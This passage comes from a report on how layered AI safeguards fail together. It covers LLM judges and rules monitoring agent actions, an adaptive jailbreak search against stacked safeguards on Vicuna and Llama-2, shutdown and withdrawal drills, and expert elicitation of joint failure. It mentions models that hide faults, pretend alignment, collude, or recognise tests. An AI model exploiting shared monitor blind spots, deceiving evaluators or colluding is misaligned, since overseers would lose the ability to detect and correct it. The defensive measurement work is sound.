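| 5 | 0.001% | 0.012% | 0.63% |

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar example for programs that vote. With a spread of difficulty that they thought plausible, five programs were about a hundred times more reliable than one. If the programs had failed independently, five would have been more than a hundred thousand times more reliable. Reaching a failure probability of one in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so these figures only illustrate how large the error from assuming independence could be.

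The measured dependence varies with the choice of test cases because the variance does. Suppose a tester doubles a test set by adding easy cases that every safeguard catches. In the example with 19% and 1%, each safeguard's failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the joint rate falls from 1.8% to 0.9%. If failures were independent, the joint rate would now be 0.25%, so the safeguards appear to fail together 3.6 times as often as they would under independence, up from 1.8 times. The conditional failure probability stays at 18%, which is a good reason to report it.

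### Choosing designs that differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both designs come from the same population. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to designs that people make different on purpose, for example by using different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each case, θA(x) and θB(x), and

joint = average of θA(x) × θB(x) = pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

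A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that method A fails on 19% of one half of the cases and 1% of the other, while method B has the opposite pattern. Each method fails on 10% of cases overall, but in each half one of them fails only 1% of the time. The joint failure probability is 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% that independence predicts. If B instead failed on 10% of the cases in each half, the joint probability would be exactly 1%.

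A developer choosing a second safeguard needs to know how often it fails on the cases where the first one fails. Its average failure rate is much less informative.

### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang's experiment, described earlier, measured dependence among safeguards on AI agents. Its set of 1,119 actions included 560 that should have been blocked. The safeguards were 174 pattern-matching rules and four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

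The two judges from Anthropic each missed 59 of the dangerous actions (10.5%). They both missed 29 of the same actions, so each missed 49% of the actions the other missed. The rules missed 12% of the actions that one of these judges missed, slightly less than their overall miss rate.

Yang converts such figures into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent safeguards that would give the same protection. If n independent safeguards each miss a fraction g of cases, together they miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint rate and solving for n gives

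n = ln(joint) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' own miss rates. For the pair of judges, g is 59/560, or 0.105, and the joint rate is 29/560, or 0.052:

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32

A developer who runs both judges gets the protection of about one and a third independent judges (95% interval 1.16 to 1.49). This number, n, is 2.06 for the rules and one of these judges, with an interval from 1.72 to 2.48.

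The measure can mislead when the safeguards differ greatly in quality. Suppose one misses 1% of cases and the other misses 50%, including every case the first one misses. The second safeguard adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.74. Yang reports each pair's lowest possible value alongside its actual value, so that readers can see how much of the score comes from the second safeguard.

The judges' results resemble the last column of the table above. If 21% of the dangerous actions are hard, and each judge independently misses half of those and none of the rest, each judge misses 10.5% of all dangerous actions and both miss 5.25%. Yang's third Anthropic judge missed 17%. If all of its misses were among the same hard actions, about 4.3% of dangerous actions would get past all three judges. The measured figure was 4.6%.

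That fit doesn't prove that difficulty causes the shared failures, because judges could also fail together if they learned from similar text. Yang tried to separate the two explanations by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many other safeguards missed it. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on which safeguards were used for the score and what counted as a miss.

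A safeguard's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added. Yang added rules covering cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when escalations to a human also counted as misses. The new rules caught none of the actions that any three of the judges had all missed. But a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions, caught a few that three judges had all missed.

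The definition of a miss also made a large difference. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a reviewer would have stopped those 47, and 9.8% if nobody was there to review them. Switching between these definitions reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The test did not include a human reviewer, so the right definition depends on the company that uses the judge.

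Yang did not conclude that rules and judges are independent. Before collecting the judges' final results, Yang decided that a finding of independence would require the whole 90% interval for the odds ratio to lie between one half and 2. The odds ratio is the odds that one safeguard misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught, so a ratio of 1 means independence. For three of the four pairs of rules and a judge, the interval would have been too wide even if the estimate had been exactly 1, because the 560 cases included too few joint misses.

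The result may also depend on where the cases came from. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two sets their developers had used to improve them, but 53% in a third set on subjects the rules didn't cover. On 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

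### Shared mistakes among language models

In Yang's test, two judges from different companies were no closer to independent than two from the same company. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran it on 431 of the dangerous actions. Together, the DeepSeek and OpenAI judges were equivalent to only 1.26 independent layers. Every pair of judges that Yang tested failed together significantly more often than it would if the judges' failures were independent.

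Other researchers have found similar patterns outside agent monitoring. Yang cites a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, which found that models are worse at overseeing models whose errors resemble their own, and another by Kim and colleagues, which found that when models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer more than half the time. Kim's result describes which wrong answer the models choose once both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models could agree on every shared error yet seldom be wrong together. Two judges that can only allow or block an action always give the same wrong answer when they miss the same danger.

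A 2026 paper by Kohli has the title *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. For votes that are all equally correlated, the usual formula for the effective number of votes is

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent votes. Yang's four original judges had a similar median phi, 0.43, when an escalation counts as a miss. But the equivalence holds only for averaged votes. A safeguard stack in which any judge can block an action does better than an average because it fails only when every judge misses.

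According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, language models have made code so much cheaper to produce that people are again writing many versions of one program. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues described earlier, voting among such programs gave less than half the expected gain, which suggests that Knight and Leveson's warning still applies. Programs written by language models have more in common than the 27 students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

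### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Yang's cases stayed the same, but a real attacker would rewrite a request after a safeguard blocked it. Alotaibi and Ahmed included such an attacker in their test of seven safeguards on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Two of the safeguards were filters for unusual text, and two were probes that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. The others were a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers, an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and a method that runs several altered copies of a request and takes a majority vote. An automated search reworded each of 100 harmful requests to find a version that got past the safeguard and made the model comply.

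They distinguish three quantities that earlier work, including a previous version of their own paper, had confused.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests eventually succeed | Can an attacker who adapts get the same kinds of help past both? |
| Same input | Give both safeguards exactly the same text | Do both fail on one request? |
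| Assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards running together | What does the developer actually face? |

Only the second quantity is the joint failure probability in the identity from the first section. A request worded to get past a text filter may be easy for the guard model to detect, so two safeguards can each fail on the same behaviour even if no single text defeats both.

Some harmful requests are easier than others to get past a model, so attack results agree across runs even without safeguards. To measure this agreement, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the whole attack against unprotected Vicuna three times. About 74% of requests succeeded each time, and the average phi between two runs was 0.62. At these rates, a request that succeeded in one run succeeded in another about 90% of the time, compared with only about 28% for a request that had failed.

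Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest value was 0.026 above the baseline of 0.62, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. So the experiment found no sign that any of these pairs shared a weakness beyond what the difficulty of the requests already produced. A developer still shouldn't subtract the baseline when estimating risk, because a request that gets through does the same harm whatever the reason the safeguards missed it. The baseline is useful for deciding whether to replace a safeguard with a different kind, since a replacement may not help much if difficulty explains the shared failures.

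When the seven safeguards judged the same 800 attack texts, two of them blocked nothing. The phi correlation between their failures was 1 because neither changed the model's answers. Two others changed the result for at most 30 of the 800 texts. A tester who didn't also record the unprotected model's answers would mistake the safeguards' ineffectiveness against this attack for a serious shared blind spot.

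Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked six of the safeguards running together, without the guard model. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests. Based on the separate tests, the expected rate was 47%, the share of requests that got past all six. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so the other five lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. They also found that four pairs of safeguards let through 7 to 9 points more than predicted.

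The paper attributes these gaps to safeguards interfering with one another, but chance in the attack could explain most of the gap for pairs. If we treat two of the runs against unprotected Vicuna as tests of two safeguards, each lets through 74% of requests. With a phi of 0.62 between the runs, 67% of requests succeed in both, which would be the predicted success rate against the two safeguards combined. The actual rate is 74%, so the prediction is 7 points too low even though there are no safeguards to interfere. When an attack succeeds partly by luck, testing safeguards separately makes the combination look safer than it is.

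Interference did affect harmless requests, where no search was involved. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. When run together, they refused 83, including 23 that none of them had refused alone. Some safeguards change the request or the model's instructions, and those changes caused refusals elsewhere in the stack.

The guard model was by far the strongest safeguard, letting through only 3% of requests, so it was almost impossible to assess for shared failure. The test is least informative for strong safeguards like this, which are the ones developers rely on most. Phi is undefined when a safeguard never fails, because its record is all zeros, and with only a few failures the value is mostly noise. If the first safeguard has no misses, there is also no way to estimate how the second performs on them.

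Harder test cases can fix this. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attacker that used a language model to rewrite its own requests, the guard let through 19%, although this attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. An analyst who had seen only the first attack would have treated the guard as nearly perfect and assigned it a low conditional failure probability on almost no evidence.

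The stronger model, Llama-2, caused the opposite difficulty. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards, and the three baseline values of phi were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had stopped after two runs, they would have had only the first value and would have wrongly concluded that no pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline.

### What the tests imply for correction strategies

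Yang and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only safeguards that judge text. They did not test whether a system accepts shutdown, whether staged checks catch a dangerous model, or whether a developer reverses a deployment in time. The difficulty model still gives a reason to expect these correction strategies to fail together. For these strategies, a case is a faulty AI system, and its difficulty is how hard the fault is to notice. A well-hidden fault can pass the staged checks, escape monitoring after release, and leave no one with a reason to shut the system down.

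Whether the shutdown button works is a separate matter, since that depends on credentials and servers. Suppose that people fail to notice a fault in 20% of systems, that this defeats both shutdown and reversal, and that each mechanism also breaks down 5% of the time for reasons of its own. Each strategy then fails 24% of the time, and independence would predict a joint failure probability of 5.8%. The real figure is

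0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.202

or about 20%. Perfect mechanisms would reduce it only to 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a test should record noticing and acting separately. A drill in which staff know that they have to shut a system down measures only the second part.

To test whether safeguards miss the same faults, a developer could train systems with deliberate faults and put each one through both the release checks and the monitoring that would follow. Even twenty systems would be a small sample, though building that many would take a lot of work. Suppose the checks miss eight of the twenty and the monitoring also misses eight, including six that the checks missed. If the two failed independently, they would miss about three of the same systems on average, and the chance of six or more would be 1.5%, so the test would provide good evidence of dependence. But it would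 give only a rough estimate of how often monitoring misses a system that the checks missed. The estimate would be six out of eight, with a 95% interval from 35% to 97%.

Running more conversations with the same twenty systems wouldn't narrow that interval, because the number of separate faults would still be twenty. Faults that a developer plants may also be easier to find than accidental ones, and a system that recognises a test may behave well during it.

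### A test design and its sample size

Before testing safeguards that judge requests or actions, the developer should write down what counts as a failure, including whether an escalation to a human counts. The test cases should be ones the developer did not use to build the safeguards. Yang found no action that the rules and any judge both missed among the 129 dangerous actions the developers had used to tune the rules. This result would have looked like perfect protection. Several versions of the same request should count as one case because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

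Each safeguard then judges every case in its original form, so that an earlier safeguard can't change what a later one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are a reason to run the cases without safeguards as well, and to repeat any attack that involves chance at least three times. The tester should also record which version of each model answered. In 50 of 112 batches, Yang requested one version of a judge but received answers from an older one, usually with no warning except the version number in the log.

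The number of test cases needed depends mainly on how many the first safeguard misses, because only those cases can be used to estimate how often the second safeguard fails when the first has failed. The table shows roughly how many misses a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting dependence, with at most about a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The figures are for a tester who already knows the second safeguard's average failure rate well.

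| Each safeguard fails | True failure rate of the second on the first one's misses | Misses needed | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 20% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 40 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Strong dependence can be detected with relatively few cases, as it was with Yang's judges, but measuring it precisely takes more. With 59 misses, Yang's estimate of 49% has a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 96 misses, which would mean testing about 910 dangerous actions instead of 560.

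A developer usually needs to show only that joint failures are rare enough, which is easier than showing independence. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and the developer can tolerate a joint failure probability of 0.1%. The second safeguard can then fail on up to 10% of the cases the first one misses. If it catches all of 30 such misses, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate on them is at most 10%. Collecting 30 misses takes about 3,000 cases. If the second safeguard fails on one of the 30, the developer needs more misses. One joint failure in 46 misses gives about the same assurance, and collecting that many takes about 4,600 cases.

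When the second safeguard is expensive, such as a human reviewer, the tester can run it on only some of the cases. Suppose an automatic filter misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The tester gives the reviewers all 100, mixed with a random 100 of the 900 that the filter caught, without revealing which is which. If the reviewers miss 20 of the first group and 9 of the second, their estimated failure rate over all 1,000 is

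(20 + 9 × 9) / 1,000 = 10.1%

because each case in the second group stands for nine. Their conditional failure probability is 20%, and the joint failure probability is 2%, twice what independence predicts. The reviewers have to read 200 requests instead of 1,000, and the estimate of the conditional probability is just as precise.

Even at these sample sizes, testing on fixed cases doesn't measure how well the safeguards work against an attacker who searches for their shared gaps. The developer should run a separate test in which people or models try to get past the whole stack, and report the result with the number of attempts the attackers had. Those attempts should not be pooled with the fixed cases, because the combined rate wouldn't describe either ordinary use or an attack.

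## Eliciting dependence from experts

Some questions about shared failure can't be answered from records or practical tests. A developer can't run staged checks on a model it hasn't built, and whether a company would withdraw a profitable product in time depends on people who may face that choice once in their careers. A developer that multiplies its safeguards' failure rates together has already answered these questions by assuming independence. The only alternative is expert judgement, which the other methods also use, for instance when a plant analyst gives a worn pump a 50% chance of failing.

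Structured elicitation collects expert judgements in a way that lets other people check them. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) recounts how the 1975 Reactor Safety Study used expert opinion only semi-formally. The studies that followed it used a documented protocol instead.

### How a structured elicitation runs

An analyst prepares the questions and combines the answers, and a facilitator runs the session. The experts need to know the subject but don't need to be statisticians. The usual advice is to use five to ten experts. For AI safeguards, they might include someone who designs release checks, someone who responds to incidents and someone whose job is to attack models. In *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed 53 case studies in which experts had judged dependence.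 Only 15% used five to ten experts, 22% used fewer than five, and 37% did not describe how they had combined the answers.

The analyst then defines each event precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. For example, "the monitor fails" is too vague, but "nobody stops the transfer within an hour of its start" can be checked.

Before asking about dependence, the analyst settles each safeguard's own failure rate, either from data or by asking the experts. Otherwise one expert may assume a 5% failure rate and another 40%, and their answers about joint failure won't be comparable. The experts also practise on questions with known answers and learn the common mistakes. They then list the reasons why both safeguards might fail, perhaps as a diagram of causes, before anyone estimates the dependence.

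Each expert answers in private, so that a confident colleague can't decide the result. In some protocols, the experts then discuss their reasons and answer again, also in private. The analyst combines the second answers and shows the experts the result, in case it implies something that none of them believes.

### Ways to ask about dependence

Most research on question formats concerns two uncertain amounts, such as how long a storm lasts and how much rain it brings. For safeguards, these could be the miss rates of a developer's staged checks and of its monitoring, meaning the share of faulty models that each will miss. The expert first gives a median for each rate, the value it is equally likely to be above or below. The wordings below adapt those that Werner and colleagues collected.

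| Format | Question | Answer if the rates are unrelated | Answer if their correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | What is the correlation between the two miss rates? | 0 | 0.6 |
| Conditional probability | Suppose the checks' miss rate turns out to be above your median. What is the probability that the monitoring's miss rate is above your median too? | 50% | 70% |
| Same side of the medians | What is the probability that both rates are above your medians or both are below? | 50% | 70% |
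| Ratio of rank correlations | How strong is the link between monitoring and shutdown, relative to the link you gave between monitoring and the checks? | 0 | 0.5, if the new link has a correlation of 0.3 |

The 70% assumes that the two rates follow a joint normal distribution, for which the probability of landing on the same side is

1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π = 0.5 + 0.64/3.14 = 0.70

The conditional and same-side questions have the same answer for any distribution, because two quantities are exactly as likely to both be above their medians as both below. An analyst choosing between the questions therefore only needs to consider which one people find easier to think about. In 1958 the statistician William Kruskal called the same-side probability perhaps the simplest measure of association, and Werner and colleagues think analysts should use it more.

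Asking for ratios helps when there are three or more safeguards, because the conditional question would then begin "suppose the checks and the monitoring both turn out worse than your medians" and get longer with each added safeguard. But Werner and colleagues report that experts asked for ratios often think about plain correlations anyway, and each answer limits the ones that can follow. If monitoring has a correlation of 0.9 with the checks and 0.8 with shutdown, the correlation between the checks and shutdown can't be below 0.46, so an expert who then says 0.2 has contradicted the earlier answers.

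A correlation between miss rates also covers only part of the dependence. Suppose each rate is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, and that, given their rates, the safeguards fail independently on any model. The joint failure probability is 4% if the rates are unrelated, and 6.25% if they are certain to be both low or both high. But a well-hidden fault can defeat both safeguards even when everyone knows the rates exactly, and none of the questions in the table covers that. A developer should instead ask experts, "Of 100 faulty models that the checks missed, how many will the monitoring miss too?" The answer gives the conditional failure probability, which includes both kinds of dependence.

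### Which format people answer best

Models that build a joint distribution from correlations need experts who can judge correlations reliably, which Clemen and Reilly (1999) admitted "may appear to be a tall order". In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) tested whether people can do this. Their two experiments compared six ways of asking people about pairs of quantities whose true correlation they could calculate. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, and the pairs included height and weight, two company shares, and a share and a stock market index.

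Asking directly for the correlation was the most accurate of the six methods, never produced mathematically inconsistent answers, and struck the students as less difficult. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth in accuracy and was among the worst for consistency. Asking for the probability of two things happening together was the least accurate, and the answers often implied impossible correlations. Training and experience with the quantities helped, and averaging one person's answers to several question formats could also help. Winkler and Clemen (2004) later found that adding experts and adding methods can each improve accuracy.

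Studies disagree about how well experts can estimate correlations directly. Some found that even trained statisticians struggle to judge a correlation from a scatterplot. A study of air pollution in Alabama, in which 14 experts answered either correlation or conditional questions, found neither type clearly better. Weather forecasters do well, probably because they get constant feedback. Experts on AI safeguards get almost none, and nobody has much everyday experience of faulty models getting past two safeguards.

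Few experts will remember that phi has a maximum value. For the earlier pair of safeguards, which fail 1% and 10% of the time, phi cannot exceed 0.30, so an expert who calls their dependence "moderate, about 0.5" has given an impossible answer. The students' success with height and weight is therefore weak support for asking experts about phi. For safeguards, a conditional question phrased as a count out of 100 seems safer, provided the analyst guards against the mistakes that made this format perform poorly.

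One mistake in judging a conditional probability is to swap the two events. Doctors, for example, confuse the chance of a positive test given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive test. Another mistake is to judge a probability higher because it fits a good story. Werner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to compare the probability that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the probability that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Of 165 people, 75 correctly said the two were equal, 69 said the first was higher, and 21 said the second was. A scheming model that fools every safeguard in turn is also easy to picture, and an expert who has one in mind may give an estimate that fits only models of that kind.

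### Checklists that produce a beta factor

Engineers who can't convene a panel for every pair of components sometimes use a checklist. Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, contains one. The engineer answers questions about two redundant channels, such as whether their cables run separately, whether different people designed them, and whether different people maintain them at different times. Each yes earns points, with extra credit for frequent automatic self-tests. The total determines the beta factor.

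| Points | Beta for logic units | Beta for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 119 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 69 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

A checklist's points come from engineering judgement, so everyone who uses the checklist is reusing one earlier elicitation. Two engineers assessing the same design should get similar answers, and they can use each question to identify an improvement.

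Copying the table for AI safeguards would be a mistake, because even the worst score gives a beta of only 10%, while two of the AI judges in Yang's experiment had a beta of nearly one half. A checklist for AI would need a new scale, with points based on measured overlaps. Yang's results suggest that using judges from different companies should get almost no points. Pairing a judge with pattern-matching rules should get many points when the rules cover the subject, and far fewer when they don't.

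For human tasks, engineers have a method that turns a verbal rating into a probability. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983, has the analyst rate the dependence between two tasks as zero, low, medium, high or complete. If the second task fails with probability p by itself, then once the first has failed it fails with probability

(1 + K × p) / (K + 1)

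where K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. Suppose a release manager misses 1% of faults and has to approve what an evaluator has already passed. If the evaluator missed a fault, the manager's chance of missing it rises to 6% under low dependence, 15% under medium and 50.5% under high. However careful the manager is, the formula never gives less than 5% unless the analyst rates the dependence as zero. That is a useful default for two people who work for the same company and read the same report.

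### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

A less numerical approach is to list the conditions under which each safeguard would fail and look for conditions that several safeguards share. Dung and Mai (2025) did this for AI alignment in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which Dung and Mai (2026) have since published in conference proceedings. They chose seven techniques:

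- Human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- AI feedback replaces most of those people with another model that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the labels of a weaker supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
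- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models and trains a stronger model on the result.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They consider seven: a cost so high that developers won't pay it, extreme or sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned from early in training, collusion between models, emergent misalignment (in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly), tasks that are no easier to evaluate than to do, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training to new situations. They filled in each cell by reasoning from the literature, without running experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory.

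| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | | Prone | Prone | | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| AI feedback | | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Weak-to-strong | | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Debate | Unclear | Prone | | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
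| Representation engineering | | | Prone | | | | Prone |
| Scientist AI | Prone | Unclear | | Unclear | | | |
| Iterated amplification | Prone | | | | | | Prone |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. The two techniques with the highest cost have few other weaknesses. Cost is an unusual failure mode because it leaves a working technique unused, like the safeguards that OpenAI switched off for its hacking tests.

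Some cells in Dung and Mai's table are debatable even by their own reasoning. They write that models trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks the technique as prone to neither. They also write that capability development is a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. A second person filling in the table independently would probably have caught these differences.

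Counting shared failure modes doesn't give a joint failure probability. To get one, an analyst needs to know how likely each condition is and how often both techniques fail when it holds. If only one condition can hold at a time,

joint = sum over conditions of (chance of the condition × chance that both fail in it)

Two techniques that share several failure modes can be less likely to fail together than two that share only one. Suppose two techniques share five failure modes, each with a 1% chance of occurring, and when any one of them occurs, both techniques fail 1% of the time. Their joint failure probability from these modes is 5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.05%. Another pair shares only one failure mode, but it has a 30% chance of occurring, and both techniques fail in a quarter of those cases. Their joint failure probability from that mode is 7.5%, or 150 times as high. The number of shared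 failure modes also depends on how finely the list is divided. Splitting "capability jumps" into extreme capability and sudden progress would add a shared failure mode to several pairs without changing any risk.

The table also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which Dung and Mai set aside to keep the analysis focused, so it does not directly cover staged scaling or reversal. A facilitator can still use its columns as prompts when experts list reasons safeguards might fail together.

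### A worked elicitation for staged scaling and reversible deployment

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its staged checks and its ability to withdraw a model would fail together. The analyst defines a faulty model as one that would cause more than $100 million of unintended damage in a year of public use if nobody stepped in. The checks fail if the developer releases a faulty model, whether it missed the fault or ignored a warning. Withdrawal fails if the damage passes $100 million before the developer withdraws the model.

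The analyst asks four questions:

1. Imagine 100 faulty models that come up for public release. How many will the developer release after its staged checks?
2. Imagine that the developer skips the checks and releases all 100. How many will it fail to withdraw before the damage passes $100 million?
3. Imagine 100 faulty models that the developer released after its staged checks. How many will it fail to withdraw in time?
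4. Imagine 100 faulty models that the developer would fail to withdraw in time. How many of them would it have released after its staged checks?

Question 3 is about the probability that one safeguard fails given that the other has failed, and question 4 is the same question with the safeguards swapped. The analyst can use both to check the expert's answers for consistency, because multiplying answers 1 and 3 should give the same joint failure probability as multiplying answers 2 and 4.

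| Invented expert | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Joint from Q1 and Q3 | Joint from Q2 and Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 45 | 60 | 9% | 9% |
| B, first answers | 30 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 15% | 6% |
| B, revised | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 6% | 6% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 8% | 8% |

Expert B's first answers can't all be true. If 30 of 100 faulty models pass the checks and the developer can't withdraw half of those 30 in time, then withdrawal fails for at least 15 of the 100, but B's second answer was 10. Given B's answers to questions 1 and 2, the answer to question 3 can be at most 10/30, or 33%. A short program can check answers against this limit during the session.

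The facilitator shows B the conflict without suggesting which number to change. B explains that they answered question 3 while thinking of a model that hides its fault on purpose, but most faulty models that pass the checks would have ordinary faults. B lowers that answer from 50 to 20. Another expert might have kept the 50 and raised the second answer, giving a much higher joint failure probability. The analyst should record B's reason along with the new number.

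An expert can pass these tests and still be wrong. Expert C's answers are perfectly consistent, but C may have misjudged how rarely a developer would withdraw a model that its own checks had approved.

To combine the answers with equal weights, the analyst averages the probabilities that the checks fail and the joint probabilities, then divides:

- checks fail: (20 + 30 + 10)/3 = 20%
- both fail: (9 + 6 + 8)/3 = 7.7%
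- reversal fails once the checks have failed: 7.7/20 = 38%

Averaging the answers to question 3 directly would give 48%. Multiplying that by 20% would give a joint probability of 9.7%, which is higher than any expert's estimate. If the safeguards failed independently, the average answers to questions 1 and 2 would imply a joint probability of only 2.3%.

The experts nearly agree on the joint probability but disagree about the reason for it. B thinks withdrawal would work in four of every five cases where the checks fail, while C thinks it would work in only one of five. This disagreement matters if the developer plans to spend money on faster withdrawal, so the analyst should report all three experts' answers alongside the average.

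Averaging experts' estimates can also create dependence that no expert believes in. If one expert thinks two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and another thinks 50%, and both think the failures are independent, the average probability that both safeguards fail is (1% + 25%)/2, or 13%. The average failure rate is 30%, which would give 9% under independence. The 13% is still the right figure for someone who can't tell which expert is correct, because learning that one safeguard had failed would make the pessimistic expert more credible.

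Experts can share mistakes too, especially in a small field where everyone reads the same papers. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) measured dependence between experts in studies at Delft University of Technology. They found less than might be expected, but thought a more sensitive measure might reveal more.

### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

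Equal weighting gives an overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

For each question an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average have one true answer below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above it. If s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four ranges, p is the expected share and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

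2N × sum of s × ln(s/p)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the calibration score.

| True answers in each range, out of 20 | Below low value | Low to median | Median to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
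| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Very overconfident | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.00001 |

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight.

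Cooke's original score doesn't seem to work for answers about correlation, so Morales-Nápoles and Worm devised a separate one. It is 1 minus the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the distribution that an expert's answers imply and the one that data support. For two normally distributed quantities with a true correlation r and an expert's correlation s, the score is

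1 − √(1 − ((1−r²)(1−s²))^(1/4) / √(1 − ((r+s)/2)²))

An exact answer scores 1, but the score falls slowly as answers become less accurate. If the true correlation is 0.6, an expert who calls the quantities independent still scores 0.75, so the choice of cut-off matters a great deal.

### Whether performance weights are worth using

In their 2018 guide, Werner and colleagues report a test of this score on rain in the Netherlands. Eight experts estimated how often the longest 5% of rain events in Rotterdam were also among the wettest 5%. Their answers implied a rank correlation between length and amount of 0.26 with equal weights and 0.58 with performance weights, while the observed correlation was 0.62. Supporters can also cite a study by Winkler and Clemen. Werner and colleagues report that the average of the best performers in that study had a smaller error than the average of everyone.

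Critics of Cooke's method, including Robert Clemen in a 2008 comment, object that the analyst often uses the same seed questions to choose the weights and to judge the result. This favours performance weights even if the experts' scores differ only by luck. A fair comparison would use some seed questions to choose the weights and the rest to judge the result, but panels rarely answer enough questions to do this well.

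The rain study illustrates the problem. The guide describes the weighted combination as better than any individual, but the combination's score of 0.960 equals the best expert's, as though that person had received all the weight. When the experts also answered a version of the question about the median, a different one came first.

| Score in the Rotterdam study | Question about the most extreme 5% | Question about the median |
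|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | 0.960 | 0.853 |
| Expert 5 | 0.832 | 0.979 |
| Equal weights | 0.814 | 0.837 |
| Performance weights | 0.960 | 0.979 |

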